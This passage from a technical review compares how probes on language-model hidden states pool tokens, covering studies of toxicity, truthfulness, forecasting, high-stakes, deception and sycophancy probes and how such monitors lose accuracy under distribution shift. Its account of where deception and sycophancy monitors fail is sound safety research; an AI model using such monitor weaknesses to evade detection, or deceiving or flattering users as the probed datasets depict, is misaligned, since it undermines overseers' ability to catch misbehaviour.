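| News, entertainment | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Commonsense morality, a dataset that asks whether an action is wrong, accounts for almost half of the average gain across the nine datasets. Only about a quarter of the improvement on that dataset appears with one-head attention. The rest appears with the additional heads, the extra network and a different training procedure. Kramár and colleagues name the extra network as a possible explanation.

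They also trained a linear probe with the same procedure as their attention probes, and its median AUROC was only 0.81. They attribute this to settings they had tuned for much larger probes, but averaging could also be part of the problem, since the paper defines its linear probe as a mean over tokens. On the three news datasets this probe scored 0.97 each time, about as well as last-token logistic regression. Its poor results came mainly from the ethics datasets. On virtue ethics, where the label depends on whether a character trait fits a short scenario, it scored 0.67, against 0.99 for last-token regression. A decoder may compute this fit only near the end of the text, and a mean also includes the earlier tokens. Training a mean probe by ordinary logistic regression would show whether averaging contributes to the poor results.

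In this appendix, the random seed affected results less than the choice of probe did. Picking the best of 100 seeds by test score raised the ten-head probe's AUROC by only 0.007 over the median seed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* follows McKenzie and colleagues in averaging the scores of three attention probes, which avoids having to choose a seed.

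### Weighting layers as well as tokens

A probe can also learn which layers to read. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combine the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combine the layers' vectors, and apply a linear classifier to the result. They compare three ways of combining, each used in both stages:

- Direct pooling takes the mean or the coordinate-wise maximum, whichever does better on validation data.
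- A scoring gate takes a softmax-weighted average, where each item's score is tanh(w·x) and w is learned.
- Self-attention lets every token (or layer) attend to every other one, as inside a transformer, and then takes the mean or maximum.

On Llama-3.2-3B, these add about 3,000, 100,000 and 35 million parameters. The table gives accuracy for the last three rows and F1 for the others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are positive) and recall (the share of positive texts that the probe flags).

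| Test | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts (ToxicChat), Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| Toxic prompts, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Toxic prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Harmful prompts (WildGuardMix), Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), Llama-3.2-3B | 94.1 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Short film-review snippets (SST-2), Llama-3.2-3B | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
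| Emotions, Llama-3.2-3B | 69.2 | 84.6 | 87.7 |

The ranking is the same in every row, and also when the three methods are trained on WildGuardMix and tested on ToxicChat (53.3, 64.8 and 72.9). The comparison doesn't include a probe on the last token's hidden state, so the results do not show whether any of the three methods beats single-token readout.

The scoring gate's success is odd, because the gate can hardly single out any token or layer. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest. In a text of 100 tokens, no token can have a weight above 7%. The model has 29 sets of hidden states, counting the input, and no layer can have a weight above 21%. The resulting mildly uneven average still beats direct pooling by 15 points on emotions.

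Weak training of the direct-pooling probe could explain part of that gap. Across about 100 configurations on ToxicChat, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for both direct pooling and the gate, depending mostly on the learning rate. Self-attention stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90. Meyoyan and Del Corro used AdamW for at most ten epochs. Direct pooling produces one fixed vector per text, so they could have trained its linear classifier with an optimiser that has no learning rate to tune.

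Self-attention is also the only pooling rule here that adds noticeable computation. On the 3B model, processing a prompt and producing one token took 26 milliseconds without a probe, 31 with the scoring gate and 40 with self-attention. Running a separate 7B safety model first took 100 milliseconds.

### Where the gains may come from

The optimiser alone can change the outcome of a comparison. EleutherAI trained its fixed-rule probes with LBFGS, which estimates the curvature of the training error and works very well on logistic regression, where the error has no misleading local minima. An attention probe's error can have such minima because its queries and values interact. When EleutherAI also trained the mean probe with AdamW, the mean probe did worse, and the eight-head probe beat it every time instead of most of the time. If a study trains every probe with AdamW, part of attention's apparent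 advantage may therefore come from a poorly trained mean probe.

Unequal training can also favour the fixed pooling rules. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) trains its mean and last-token probes for 200 epochs and keeps the best checkpoint, but trains its attention and rolling-mean probes for only one epoch. If attention performs worse under these conditions, that is weak evidence against attention pooling.

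Learned attention is also harder to train on small or unbalanced datasets, since the probe has to learn where the evidence is as well as what it looks like. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes to flag unsafe chatbot answers, using 600 of the 1,000 prompts in each dataset for training. In one dataset, BeaverTails, only 2% to 12% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, which leaves roughly 12 to 73 unsafe training examples. The probes used each token's angular distances to 600 reference examples, rather than the hidden states themselves, so that a probe trained on one model could work on another.

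With these distance features, one-head attention did clearly worse than a matching mean probe. Giving the rare unsafe answers more weight in training helped attention substantially but did not close the gap, and stronger weight decay added only a little. The same reweighting did not help the mean probe overall. On BeaverTails, attention was close to the mean for short answers and much worse for long ones, which would fit the softmax dispersion described earlier. On the other dataset, however, the largest remaining gap was for medium-length answers.

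The two rules performed about equally well when the same study applied them to ordinary hidden states. The failure therefore came from combining attention with distance features, and the study does not establish why. The reweighting result is still a useful warning that attention pooling may do worse on unbalanced data because there are too few positive examples to learn the query.

Added capacity is the hardest factor to isolate. Meyoyan and Del Corro argue that their gains come mainly from where the probe reads. As evidence, they varied the self-attention probe from 18 million to 283 million parameters, and F1 on ToxicChat stayed between 82.8 and 84.5 with no clear trend. But the smallest of these probes is about 200 times the size of the scoring gate, and ToxicChat has only 10,166 prompts, including the test set. The ablation shows that capacity beyond 18 million parameters is unnecessary,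 but their argument needs a comparison with a network of that size applied to the mean vector, which the ablation does not provide. *ReLope* comes closer to such a control by using the same classifier for its last-token and attention probes, although the attention probe also reads one layer earlier.

### Reading a property or assembling it

Some researchers treat a successful probe as evidence about the language model. For example, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes, including those that pool, as reading out information the model represents internally. A common objection is that a flexible probe may learn to do the task itself. This objection is stronger for a learned pooler, because it combines many hidden states, none of which needs to contain the answer.

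For a single head, there is an exact limit to what the probe can assemble. The softmax denominator is positive, so multiplying by it does not change whether the score exceeds a threshold t:

s > t exactly when Σⱼ e^(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ − t) > 0

Each term in this sum depends on only one hidden state. A one-head probe therefore classifies by adding separate contributions from the tokens, as a mean probe does, though each contribution can be non-linear.

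Suppose that hidden states recorded only whether each word is singular or plural, and that the probe had to detect when a subject and verb disagree. Together, the two disagreeing pairs (plural subject with singular verb, and the reverse) contain the same four words as the two agreeing pairs, so the sums for the disagreeing pairs have the same total as the sums for the agreeing pairs. The disagreeing pairs therefore cannot both have positive sums while the agreeing pairs both have sums of zero or less, so no one-head probe can solve the task from these states.

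Two heads can. Let the first head put nearly all its weight on the verb if it is plural, and otherwise on the subject, and give a value of 1 only to a plural subject. Let the second do the same with subject and verb exchanged:

| Subject | Verb | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | Singular | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural | Singular | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Singular | Plural | 0 | 1 | 1 |
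| Plural | Plural | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 1 exactly when the words disagree, although no hidden state contains that information. If a one-head probe solves such a task, the language model must have combined the two words somewhere in its hidden states. This does not follow if the probe has two or more heads. The extra network of Kramár and colleagues would not change the one-head limit, since it processes each token separately, but the limit does not apply to their probe because it has ten heads. Self-attention also compares tokens directly.

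None of this proves that trained probes with many heads build such relations, and a probe can assemble an answer without them. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiment with relative clauses, much of the mean-pooling probe's accuracy came from individual words, and a learned pooler can pick out informative words even more easily.

Training the same attention probe on the input layer, or on a copy of the model with random weights, gives a baseline. Only accuracy above that baseline can count as evidence of what the language model has computed. Meyoyan and Del Corro report no such control, so their scores show that hidden states support good moderation, but not that the model itself represents a prompt as toxic. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to catch toxic prompts.

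### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights on their own do not explain a probe's verdict. A token's contribution is its weight times its value score, and a heavily weighted token with an ordinary value changes little. If uⱼ = v·hⱼ is the value score of token j in a one-head probe, removing that token from the average and rescaling the other weights changes the score by

aⱼ(s − uⱼ) / (1 − aⱼ)

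Two tokens with nearly equal attention weights can differ in whether removing them changes the verdict. In the four-token example from the first section, the query (1, 0) put 92% of the weight on the second token. Removing that token lowers the score from 2.60 to −2.06 and changes the verdict from yes to no. The query (0, 1) put 89% on the fourth token, but removing it only raises the score from −4.56 to −0.80, so the verdict stays no.

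The pooling weights also apply to hidden states, not words. A hidden state includes information from other tokens, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect something said much earlier. Measuring a word's effect requires deleting it from the text and rerunning the language model.

Researchers can still use attention weights to decide what to investigate. EleutherAI found that the one-head probe attended to gender-related words on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labeled with both gender and occupation. Those words are proper evidence for gender, but a probe that attended to them when predicting occupation might be relying on a shortcut that could fail on other data. EleutherAI also measured the entropy of the weights and found that they generally spread more evenly over the text when the probe has more heads, which makes such patterns harder to read.

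Layer weights need the same caution. Meyoyan and Del Corro found that their scoring gate spread its weight over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts and concentrated it on the input and the last two layers for harmless ones. When the probe misclassified a prompt, the weights resembled those of the predicted class, so weights typical of a class do not show that the prediction is right.

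## Pooling comparisons inside studies of other questions

Researchers who use probes for some other purpose often try a second or third aggregation rule as a check, usually in an appendix. Their main result rarely depends on which rule scores best, so they have less at stake than someone proposing a new pooling method. But they still have a reason to favor their default rule, and they have usually chosen the layer, the prompt and the training settings while using it. Another rule may score lower with those settings than it would with its own.

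### A last-token direction applied to every token

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's hidden states is also the best one to add to those states to steer the model towards the concept. They studied two concepts, whether an answer to a question is true and whether a Yelp review is positive, in three decoders with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They read the last token in all their main experiments.

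Their probe direction comes from a formula:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two classes' average hidden states, Σ is the within-class covariance, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects w. When λ is large, w reduces to Δμ, and as λ shrinks, w gives more weight to directions in which texts of the same class barely differ.

In an appendix, Sadeghi and Becker compared the last token with two kinds of pooling over the tokens of the answer or review. For the maximum, they kept the form of the direction computed from last-token states, scored every token with it and took the highest score. For the mean, they recomputed Δμ and Σ from averaged states. Each rule could choose its own λ on one held-out set, and the table gives the AUROC on another:

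| Concept | Model | Last token | Change with maximum of scores | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

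Max pooling performed worse in all six cases. For truthfulness in Gemma, it raised the chance of ranking a false answer above a true one from 3.1% to 13.2%. The choice of layer mattered less, changing the AUROC by at most 0.04 beyond three-eighths of the models' depth.

Sadeghi and Becker point out that they never fitted a direction on the states of all tokens, so the loss from max pooling shows only that a last-token direction transfers poorly to other positions, not that max pooling is a bad rule. They also took the maximum of scores from a direction computed on averaged states. This never beat reading the last token, but that combination is mismatched too. They corrected their statistics for 18 comparisons, three alternatives on each of six pairs of model and concept.

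The formula for w suggests one way the mismatch can hurt. Suppose the classes differ by 2 in the first coordinate, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the second coordinate they differ by only 0.1, but the noise at the last token is also 0.1, perhaps because every text ends with a full stop. With λ near zero, the weights are 2/1 = 2 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. The separation at the last token is then 2.2 noise units, which gives an AUROC of 0.94. Suppose the noise in the second coordinate is 1 at other tokens, where the words vary. The same weights multiply that noise by ten, so the separation falls to 0.5 noise units and a single such token gives an AUROC of 0.64.

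A larger λ mostly fixes the problem in this example. At λ = 1, the separation is about 2.0 at both kinds of token. But in the experiment, λ was chosen separately for max pooling, which still did worse, so this kind of noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The choice of positive class may also be part of the explanation. Sadeghi and Becker labelled true answers as positive, so an answer that starts plausibly and ends with an error can get a high maximum score from its opening. Because one false detail makes an otherwise true answer false, taking the lowest truth score, which is equivalent to taking the highest falsehood score, would fit better. Swapping the labels only flips the sign of the score for a last-token or mean probe, but it changes which token determines the maximum.

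The mean had its own direction and came much closer. It did significantly worse on truthfulness for Llama and Gemma, and none of its gains on sentiment remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does little harm on sentiment because sentiment is spread over the whole review.

### Retraining on sentences from company reports

Hazenoot and colleagues retrained their probes for every rule. They asked whether probes can measure what a text is about better than the language model's own yes-or-no answer. Their data contain 2,000 sentences from company reports and news for each of three topics (environmental, social and governance). They used four decoders with 8 to 31 billion parameters, trained a linear classifier on each layer, and then combined the layers' scores with a logistic regression.

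With the best model for each topic, the last token gave the highest accuracy on environmental sentences (95.1%), while the coordinate-wise maximum gave the highest on social (92.2%) and governance (86.4%) sentences. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the last token is a rich enough summary for the easy environmental task, and that the maximum helps on the harder ones by catching a few strong signals.

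The scores support this explanation only weakly. On environmental sentences, the last token scored higher than the maximum in two models and lower in the other two, never by more than 0.4 points. On governance, the winning Llama model scored 86.4% with the maximum and 86.0% with the last token, but a separate test on 500 sentences reversed the order, with 87.4% for the maximum and 87.6% for the last token. These gaps are well within the uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way on the larger governance set.

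The difference is clearer for social sentences, where the maximum beat the last token by 1.5 to 1.9 points in the Llama model and both Qwen models. But governance is the hardest of the three topics, so if difficulty favoured the maximum, its lead should be at least as clear there.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than most of these differences. Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence inside a longer prompt that asks about the topic, so the "last token" comes after a question and its state helps prepare the answer. This resembles the summary prompts described earlier. On governance, they tried seven prompts with three of the models, from the bare sentence to detailed definitions:

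| Model | Range of accuracy over seven prompts, last token | Same, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 3.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.8 points | 1.6 points |

In Gemma, the prompt even determines which rule scores higher, so a study that tried only one of the seven prompts could have reported either ranking. The mean scored between 85.4% and 87.0% on all seven. The last token scored 83.0% on the bare sentence and 87.8% on its best prompt.

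The mean had a clearer advantage when the aim was to measure how much of a text concerns a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences about the topic, and scored them with probes trained on single sentences. They then measured the rank correlation between the scores and the number of relevant sentences, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The mean reached 0.82 to 0.93. The pooling rule with the best validation accuracy on single sentences reached 0.61 to 0.89, and it beat the mean in only one of twelve combinations of model and topic. Dilution is useful here because irrelevant sentences lower the mean, which therefore tracks the share of relevant ones.

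### When the language model trains too

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, compared classifiers attached to a decoder with decoders trained to write out the label. They tested the rules on Llama-3.2-3B with two collections of patents. One is an internal set in which each text has one of five labels, and the other is a public set in which a text can have several of 14 labels. The table gives average F1 over four random seeds:

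| Rule | Five classes, one label | Fourteen classes, several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.853 | 0.866 |
| Mean | 0.864 | 0.851 |
| Coordinate-wise maximum | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Learnable CLS token | 0.301 | 0.000 |

The paper's text gives a gap of at most 0.014 between last-token and mean pooling, but the rounded scores differ by 0.015 on the second collection. On the first collection, the gap is 0.011, which amounts to four or five of the 400 test patents. The max-pooling score on that collection excludes one run that failed with an F1 of 0.27.

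These results are only weak evidence about probes on frozen models. Yousefiramandi and Cooney left the original weights unchanged but trained small added matrices in every layer, so the hidden states could adapt to whichever pooling rule was used, as in fine-tuned encoders. Scores also varied widely between runs. The same last-token configuration scored 0.785 on the second collection in the main experiment and 0.858 in a separate training run, a difference about five times as large as that between last-token and mean pooling.

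The learnable CLS token gets an F1 of exactly zero, and the causal mask is a likely cause. Yousefiramandi and Cooney put the token in front of the text, so if the classifier reads the token at its own position, the mask prevents it from attending to the text. Every text then gets the same vector and the same answer, however long the model trains. A constant answer gives an F1 of zero when none of the 14 labels passes the threshold. Yousefiramandi and Cooney attribute the collapse to the frozen base model and a limited training budget.

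### Averaging products of scores

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* adds a rule that none of the other studies tests. Its probes predict whether a language model's forecast of a real event will prove correct. For the main model, an 8-billion-parameter decoder trained for forecasting, the paper sweeps all 36 layers, several positions in the model's reasoning and three rules: the mean, attention and covariance pooling. In its simplest form, covariance pooling computes

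s = (1/n) Σⱼ (l·hⱼ)(r·hⱼ) + b

where l and r are two learned weight vectors. Larger versions combine many such products. Despite the name, the rule never multiplies the state of one token by that of another. It gives each token a quadratic score and averages the scores, so it cannot compare two tokens any more than a one-head attention probe can.

Squaring helps with sparse evidence. In the earlier example of one token at 5s among n tokens of Gaussian noise, if l and r both pick out the signal, the token adds 25s²/n to the average, while the noise in an average of squares is √2·s²/√n. The separation is therefore 25/√(2n), which is 1.8 at 100 tokens and 0.18 at 10,000, compared with 0.5 and 0.05 for the plain mean. Squaring increases the separation by a constant factor of about 3.5, but the separation still shrinks with length at the same rate as for the plain mean.

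In the sweep, covariance probes ranked correct and incorrect forecasts about as well as attention probes did, but their probabilities were better calibrated, whereas attention probes were persistently overconfident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the prediction turns out right. It was 0.044 for the chosen covariance probe and 0.093 for the probabilities the model itself wrote.

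Overconfidence is a weak argument against attention pooling, because rescaling the scores on validation data can often reduce it without changing their order or the AUROC. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the covariance probe did rank forecasts better than the mean probe, with an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.768. However, the covariance probe read layer 26 and the mean probe read layer 28, so the difference in layers may explain some or all of the gap.

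Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, arrived at almost the same rule. They generated about two million short English stories with known topics, themes and styles, trained small language models on them, and used probes to check whether the models had learned these properties. They tried the mean, a softmax and a plain learned weighting, in which each token's weight is p·hⱼ/n for a learned vector p. Such weights can be negative and need not sum to one. A linear classifier v on the weighted sum gives

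s = (1/n) Σⱼ (p·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) + b

which is covariance pooling with a single pair of vectors.

Finke and colleagues reported that this rule did best "by far". The mean did poorly, probably because it could not filter out uninformative tokens, and the softmax often concentrated on a single token. They give no scores, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was or whether it held for every label. The result agrees with the forecasting study, but the two may not be independent, because Thomas Dooms is an author of the SimpleStories paper and the forecasting study credits covariance probes partly to a 2026 paper by Dooms and others.

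Finke and colleagues also probed a model with random weights, a control that is necessary when the pooler is learned. These probes reached about 40% relative accuracy, which was better than chance but far below the probes on the trained model.

### How far the score moves

The table separates changes that involve retraining the probe from those that affect only how it is read. Positive numbers mean the second rule scored higher.

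| Study | Change of rule | What the researchers refitted | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Last token to maximum of scores | Nothing except the choice of λ | −0.043 to −0.101 AUROC |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Last token to mean | Probe direction | −0.016 to +0.015 AUROC |
| Hazenoot and colleagues, environmental | Last token to coordinate-wise maximum | Probe | −0.004 to +0.002 accuracy |
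| Hazenoot and colleagues, social, Llama and Qwen | Last token to coordinate-wise maximum | Probe | +0.015 to +0.019 accuracy |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Last token to mean | Classifier and added model weights | +0.011 and −0.015 F1 |
| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Last token to coordinate-wise maximum | Classifier and added model weights | −0.019 and −0.026 F1 |
| *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* | Mean to covariance | Probe, at a different layer | +0.022 AUROC |
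| Finke and colleagues | Mean to learned weighting | Probe | Improvement of unknown size |

No reported change exceeds 0.03 when the probe is retrained, but the score drops by up to 0.10 when it is not. The rows use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. Sadeghi and Becker, however, test two pooling rules on the same texts and models with the same measure. In their results, max pooling without retraining always changes the score more than mean pooling with retraining.

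That contrast still combines two causes, because the maximum differs from the mean as a rule and also lacks a direction of its own. To separate them, one would fit a direction for each rule and read it with both:

| Direction fitted for | Read at the last token | Read with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Matched | Tested by Sadeghi and Becker, mismatched |
| Maximum | Missing | Missing |

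The missing matched case matters most. If it scored close to the last token, the mismatch would explain the loss, but if it stayed 0.10 lower, the maximum itself would.

A mismatch can be justified when a monitor has to read every token as it arrives but its training labels apply to whole texts. The mismatched score is then the relevant one for deployment, but it does not measure how much information the hidden states contain.

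### Which tokens count as the text

Two probes that both use "the mean" can measure different things if one averages over the whole response and the other over its final tokens. Suppose a deception probe reads responses with 96 tokens of reasoning followed by a four-token answer, and deceptive responses score 0.5 lower than honest ones on the reasoning tokens but 0.5 higher on the answer tokens. The average over all 100 tokens is then 0.46 lower for deceptive responses, which puts the AUROC below 0.5, but the average over the last four tokens is 0.5 higher, which puts it above 0.5.

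Suppose a researcher tests whether the format matters by replacing every response with a short fixed sentence that states the chosen answer. If the new sentence carries no sign of deception, both differences go to zero and both AUROCs move to 0.5. One probe's AUROC rises and the other's falls, but neither probe detects deception better than chance. A researcher who tried only one set of tokens would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of format in general.

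The choice of tokens can also let the answer leak into the probe's input. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* cuts off the model's final answer before probing, but the reasoning sometimes already contains the answer or a stated probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's AUROC across all 2,960 test responses was 0.099 higher than that of the model's stated confidence. Across the 423 usable responses without such a leak, it was 0.055 higher, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

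### What a paper has to report

For a reader to compare one probe's accuracy with another's, a paper needs to state:

1. Which tokens the probe reads, including any prompt wording, chat markers or special tokens, and how long the texts in each class are.
2. The aggregation rule in training and the rule in use. For a maximum, this includes whether it applies to coordinates or scores, and which class is positive.
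3. Whether the language model's weights stayed frozen.
4. What the researchers tuned separately for each rule, such as the layer, the regularisation and the prompt, and which data they used to choose.
5. The score of every rule they tried, including discarded rules and failed runs.
6. The uncertainty of the difference between rules on the same test texts.

Separate error bars for two rules are not enough for the last item, because both rules find many of the same texts easy or hard. Let q be the share of test texts that exactly one of the two probes gets right. For a small difference in accuracy, the standard error of that difference is about

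√(q/n)

where n is now the number of test texts. If the probes differ in this way on 6% of 500 texts, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so a one-point lead means very little. It takes about 2,400 texts for a one-point lead to equal two standard errors. That calculation treats the fitted probes as fixed, and variation between training seeds comes on top of it.

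## Tests on text unlike the training data

Most of the comparisons so far tested probes on the same kind of text they were trained on. Builders of a chatbot monitor can rarely match the training texts to the texts it will process, because they usually train it before they know what users will send. A difference between training and test texts, called a distribution shift, can reverse the ranking of aggregation rules, because a probe can learn where the evidence happens to appear in the training texts.

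### How a learned position fails

Suppose that every text has 100 tokens, and that in positive training texts the ten tokens of the last sentence each score higher than the rest by s, where s is again the noise in a token score. An attention probe can learn to spread its weight evenly over the last sentence. On held-out texts of the same kind, its separation is then √10 ≈ 3.2 noise units, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. The mean over all 100 tokens has a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76.

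If the evidence moves to the first sentence, the attention probe gives it no weight, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. Mean pooling still achieves an AUROC of 0.76.

The attention probe could have avoided this by learning a query that picks out dangerous vocabulary instead of the end of the text. But both queries produce the same weights on the training texts, so neither the training error nor the error on held-out texts of the same kind gives a reason to prefer one over the other.

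Last-token readout fits the probe's direction only to hidden states at a position chosen in advance. If the training texts end with a user's question and the test texts end with a chatbot's reply, the probe is applied to a kind of token it was never fitted to. A mean probe is fitted to a mixture of many kinds of token, so a change in any one of them harms its accuracy less. Taking the maximum doesn't tie the probe to a fixed position, but the result depends on the highest-scoring words, and a word that signals danger in the training texts may be harmless elsewhere.

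### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context suggests that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts for them, all single messages of roughly 20 to 200 words. They trained probes with six rules (mean, maximum of scores, last token, maximum of rolling means, softmax and attention) on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, three times each with different random seeds. Then they tested the probes on six outside collections, with labels also from GPT-4o:

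| Test set | Content | Texts | Average tokens | Difference in word use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Conversations with a chatbot, some harmful | 2,984 | 276 | 1.77 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations with tool use | 734 | 804 | 2.11 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 | 1.76 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | 86 | 328 | 2.50 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 | 1.81 |
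| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 | 0.82 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word frequencies of the test set and those of the training texts, which is zero when the frequencies are identical. The held-out synthetic texts have a divergence of 0.02 and an average length of 99 tokens. Three of the outside sets also contain conversations with several turns. Kramár and colleagues list multiple turns and long inputs among the shifts that are difficult for language models themselves.

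The probes scored above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts and averaged about 0.916 on the outside datasets. They reached 0.95 on Anthropic HH and 0.90 on Aya, although Aya's vocabulary is much closer to that of the training texts. Noisy labels may partly explain the lower score on Aya, since pairs of human annotators agreed on only 58% of a small sample from it.

Attention did best overall, but only slightly better than softmax and the mean. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means also trailed, except on MTS Dialog, where they nearly matched the three leaders. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in those conversations may depend on specific words. That is plausible, but the set has only 86 conversations. An AUROC of 0.9 on 43 positive and 43 negative texts has a standard error of about 0.035, and the paper's error bars cover only the variation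 between training runs. McKenzie and colleagues report no similar result for MT Samples, the other medical set, which has seven times as many texts.

The ranking of the top three probes is also uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues chose attention as their best probe because it had the highest average on development data, which came from four of the six collections. However, softmax scored slightly higher on the test data.

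Mean pooling performed best with fewer than about 100 training texts. The attention probe's extra vector cannot fully explain why it needed more data, because the softmax probe also needed more and has no more weights than the mean probe. A softmax probe fitted to few texts may concentrate on the wrong tokens.

Labelled texts from the target collection made a larger difference than the choice among the three leading rules. In a post about the study, McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 such texts raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97.

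### Three behaviours and five probes

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Nimun Bajwa and Massimo Poesio repeated part of this test on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added two other behaviours. They computed each probe's direction either by taking the difference between the two classes' average hidden states or by logistic regression. They tried each method with the last token and with the mean over tokens, and also trained a one-head attention probe.

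The training data for deception consists of 306 true facts, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The last five words of each fact are cut off, and the probes read only what remains of the fact, which is identical in both versions. The first outside test set, AI Liar, has 54 texts and also pairs identical answers with different instructions. The second, Roleplaying, has 742 texts, and the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ.

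For high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio used part of McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic data and tested on Anthropic HH. For sycophancy, a user states a belief, and the positive texts are replies that agree with a false one. The training texts cover cities, translations, companies and general claims, while the outside set covers arithmetic. The table gives the AUROC for each probe:

| Test set | Difference, last | Difference, mean | Logistic, last | Logistic, mean | Attention |
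|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same kind | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High stakes, same kind | 0.885 | 0.962 | 0.968 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Anthropic HH | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy, same kind | 0.976 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| Arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

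Three probes tie at 1.000 on deception texts like the training data, so that test gives no basis for choosing among them. On Roleplaying, their scores range from 0.654 to 0.706. Of the two last-token probes, logistic regression beats difference of means by 0.048 on texts like the training data, but trails it by 0.141 on AI Liar and by 0.115 on Roleplaying.

A likely reason is that the training sentences are cut off, so their last token is a word in mid-sentence, such as "as" in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". In both outside sets, the last token comes at the end of a complete answer. Logistic regression may have relied on directions that have little noise only at the training position, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. The difference of means does not adjust for noise, so it loses less accuracy when the noise changes.

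Of the four outside sets, attention scores higher than the logistic mean on AI Liar and arithmetic, which keep the format of the training texts, and lower on Roleplaying and Anthropic HH, which do not. This pattern is expected from the argument about learned positions. But four sets are few, and attention's lead of 0.015 on AI Liar means little because that set is so small.

Differences in regularisation could also produce the pattern. Bajwa and Poesio penalised large weights strongly in logistic regression but weakly in the attention probe, which they trained for 200 steps without early stopping. A simple check would be to replace the trained attention probe's token weights with equal ones and test it again on Anthropic HH. If its score rose towards that of the mean probe, the learned query would be causing the low score.

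None of the five probes would be usable as a monitor on Anthropic HH at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attention probe catches 7.3% of the high-stakes conversations and the logistic mean probe catches 5.1%. On synthetic texts of the same kind, they catch 94.4% and 86.2%.

### When the evidence stays at the end

Sycophancy is the only behaviour for which last-token readout performs best. The replies follow a template such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5", so sycophantic and truthful replies to the same claim differ only in the answer near the end. Averaging dilutes that difference by including the shared opening. Attention stays competitive because it can put more weight on the answer, as in one example where the answer received 38% of the weight.

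The arithmetic texts use the same template as the training texts, so the evidence appears in the same place. The result therefore shows that reading the last token can still work when the subject changes. We can infer little from it about changes of format, such as a reply that agrees with the user in its first sentence and then explains at length.

There is a second reason for caution. Bajwa and Poesio included truthful replies that agree with a correct belief, to penalise probes that merely detect agreement. These make up 29% of the negative training texts. A probe that detects agreement perfectly but knows nothing about truth would rank a sycophantic reply above the other 71% and tie with these, for an AUROC of

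0.71 + ½ × 0.29 = 0.855

If the arithmetic set has a similar share, only two of the five probes beat this figure on it, scoring 0.879 and 0.861. All five beat it on texts like the training data. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut. Comparing scores on sycophantic and truthful agreement alone would show whether the probes rely on it. Until then, the ranking of the rules on arithmetic may mostly reflect how well they detect agreement.

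### The missing fifth of an AUROC

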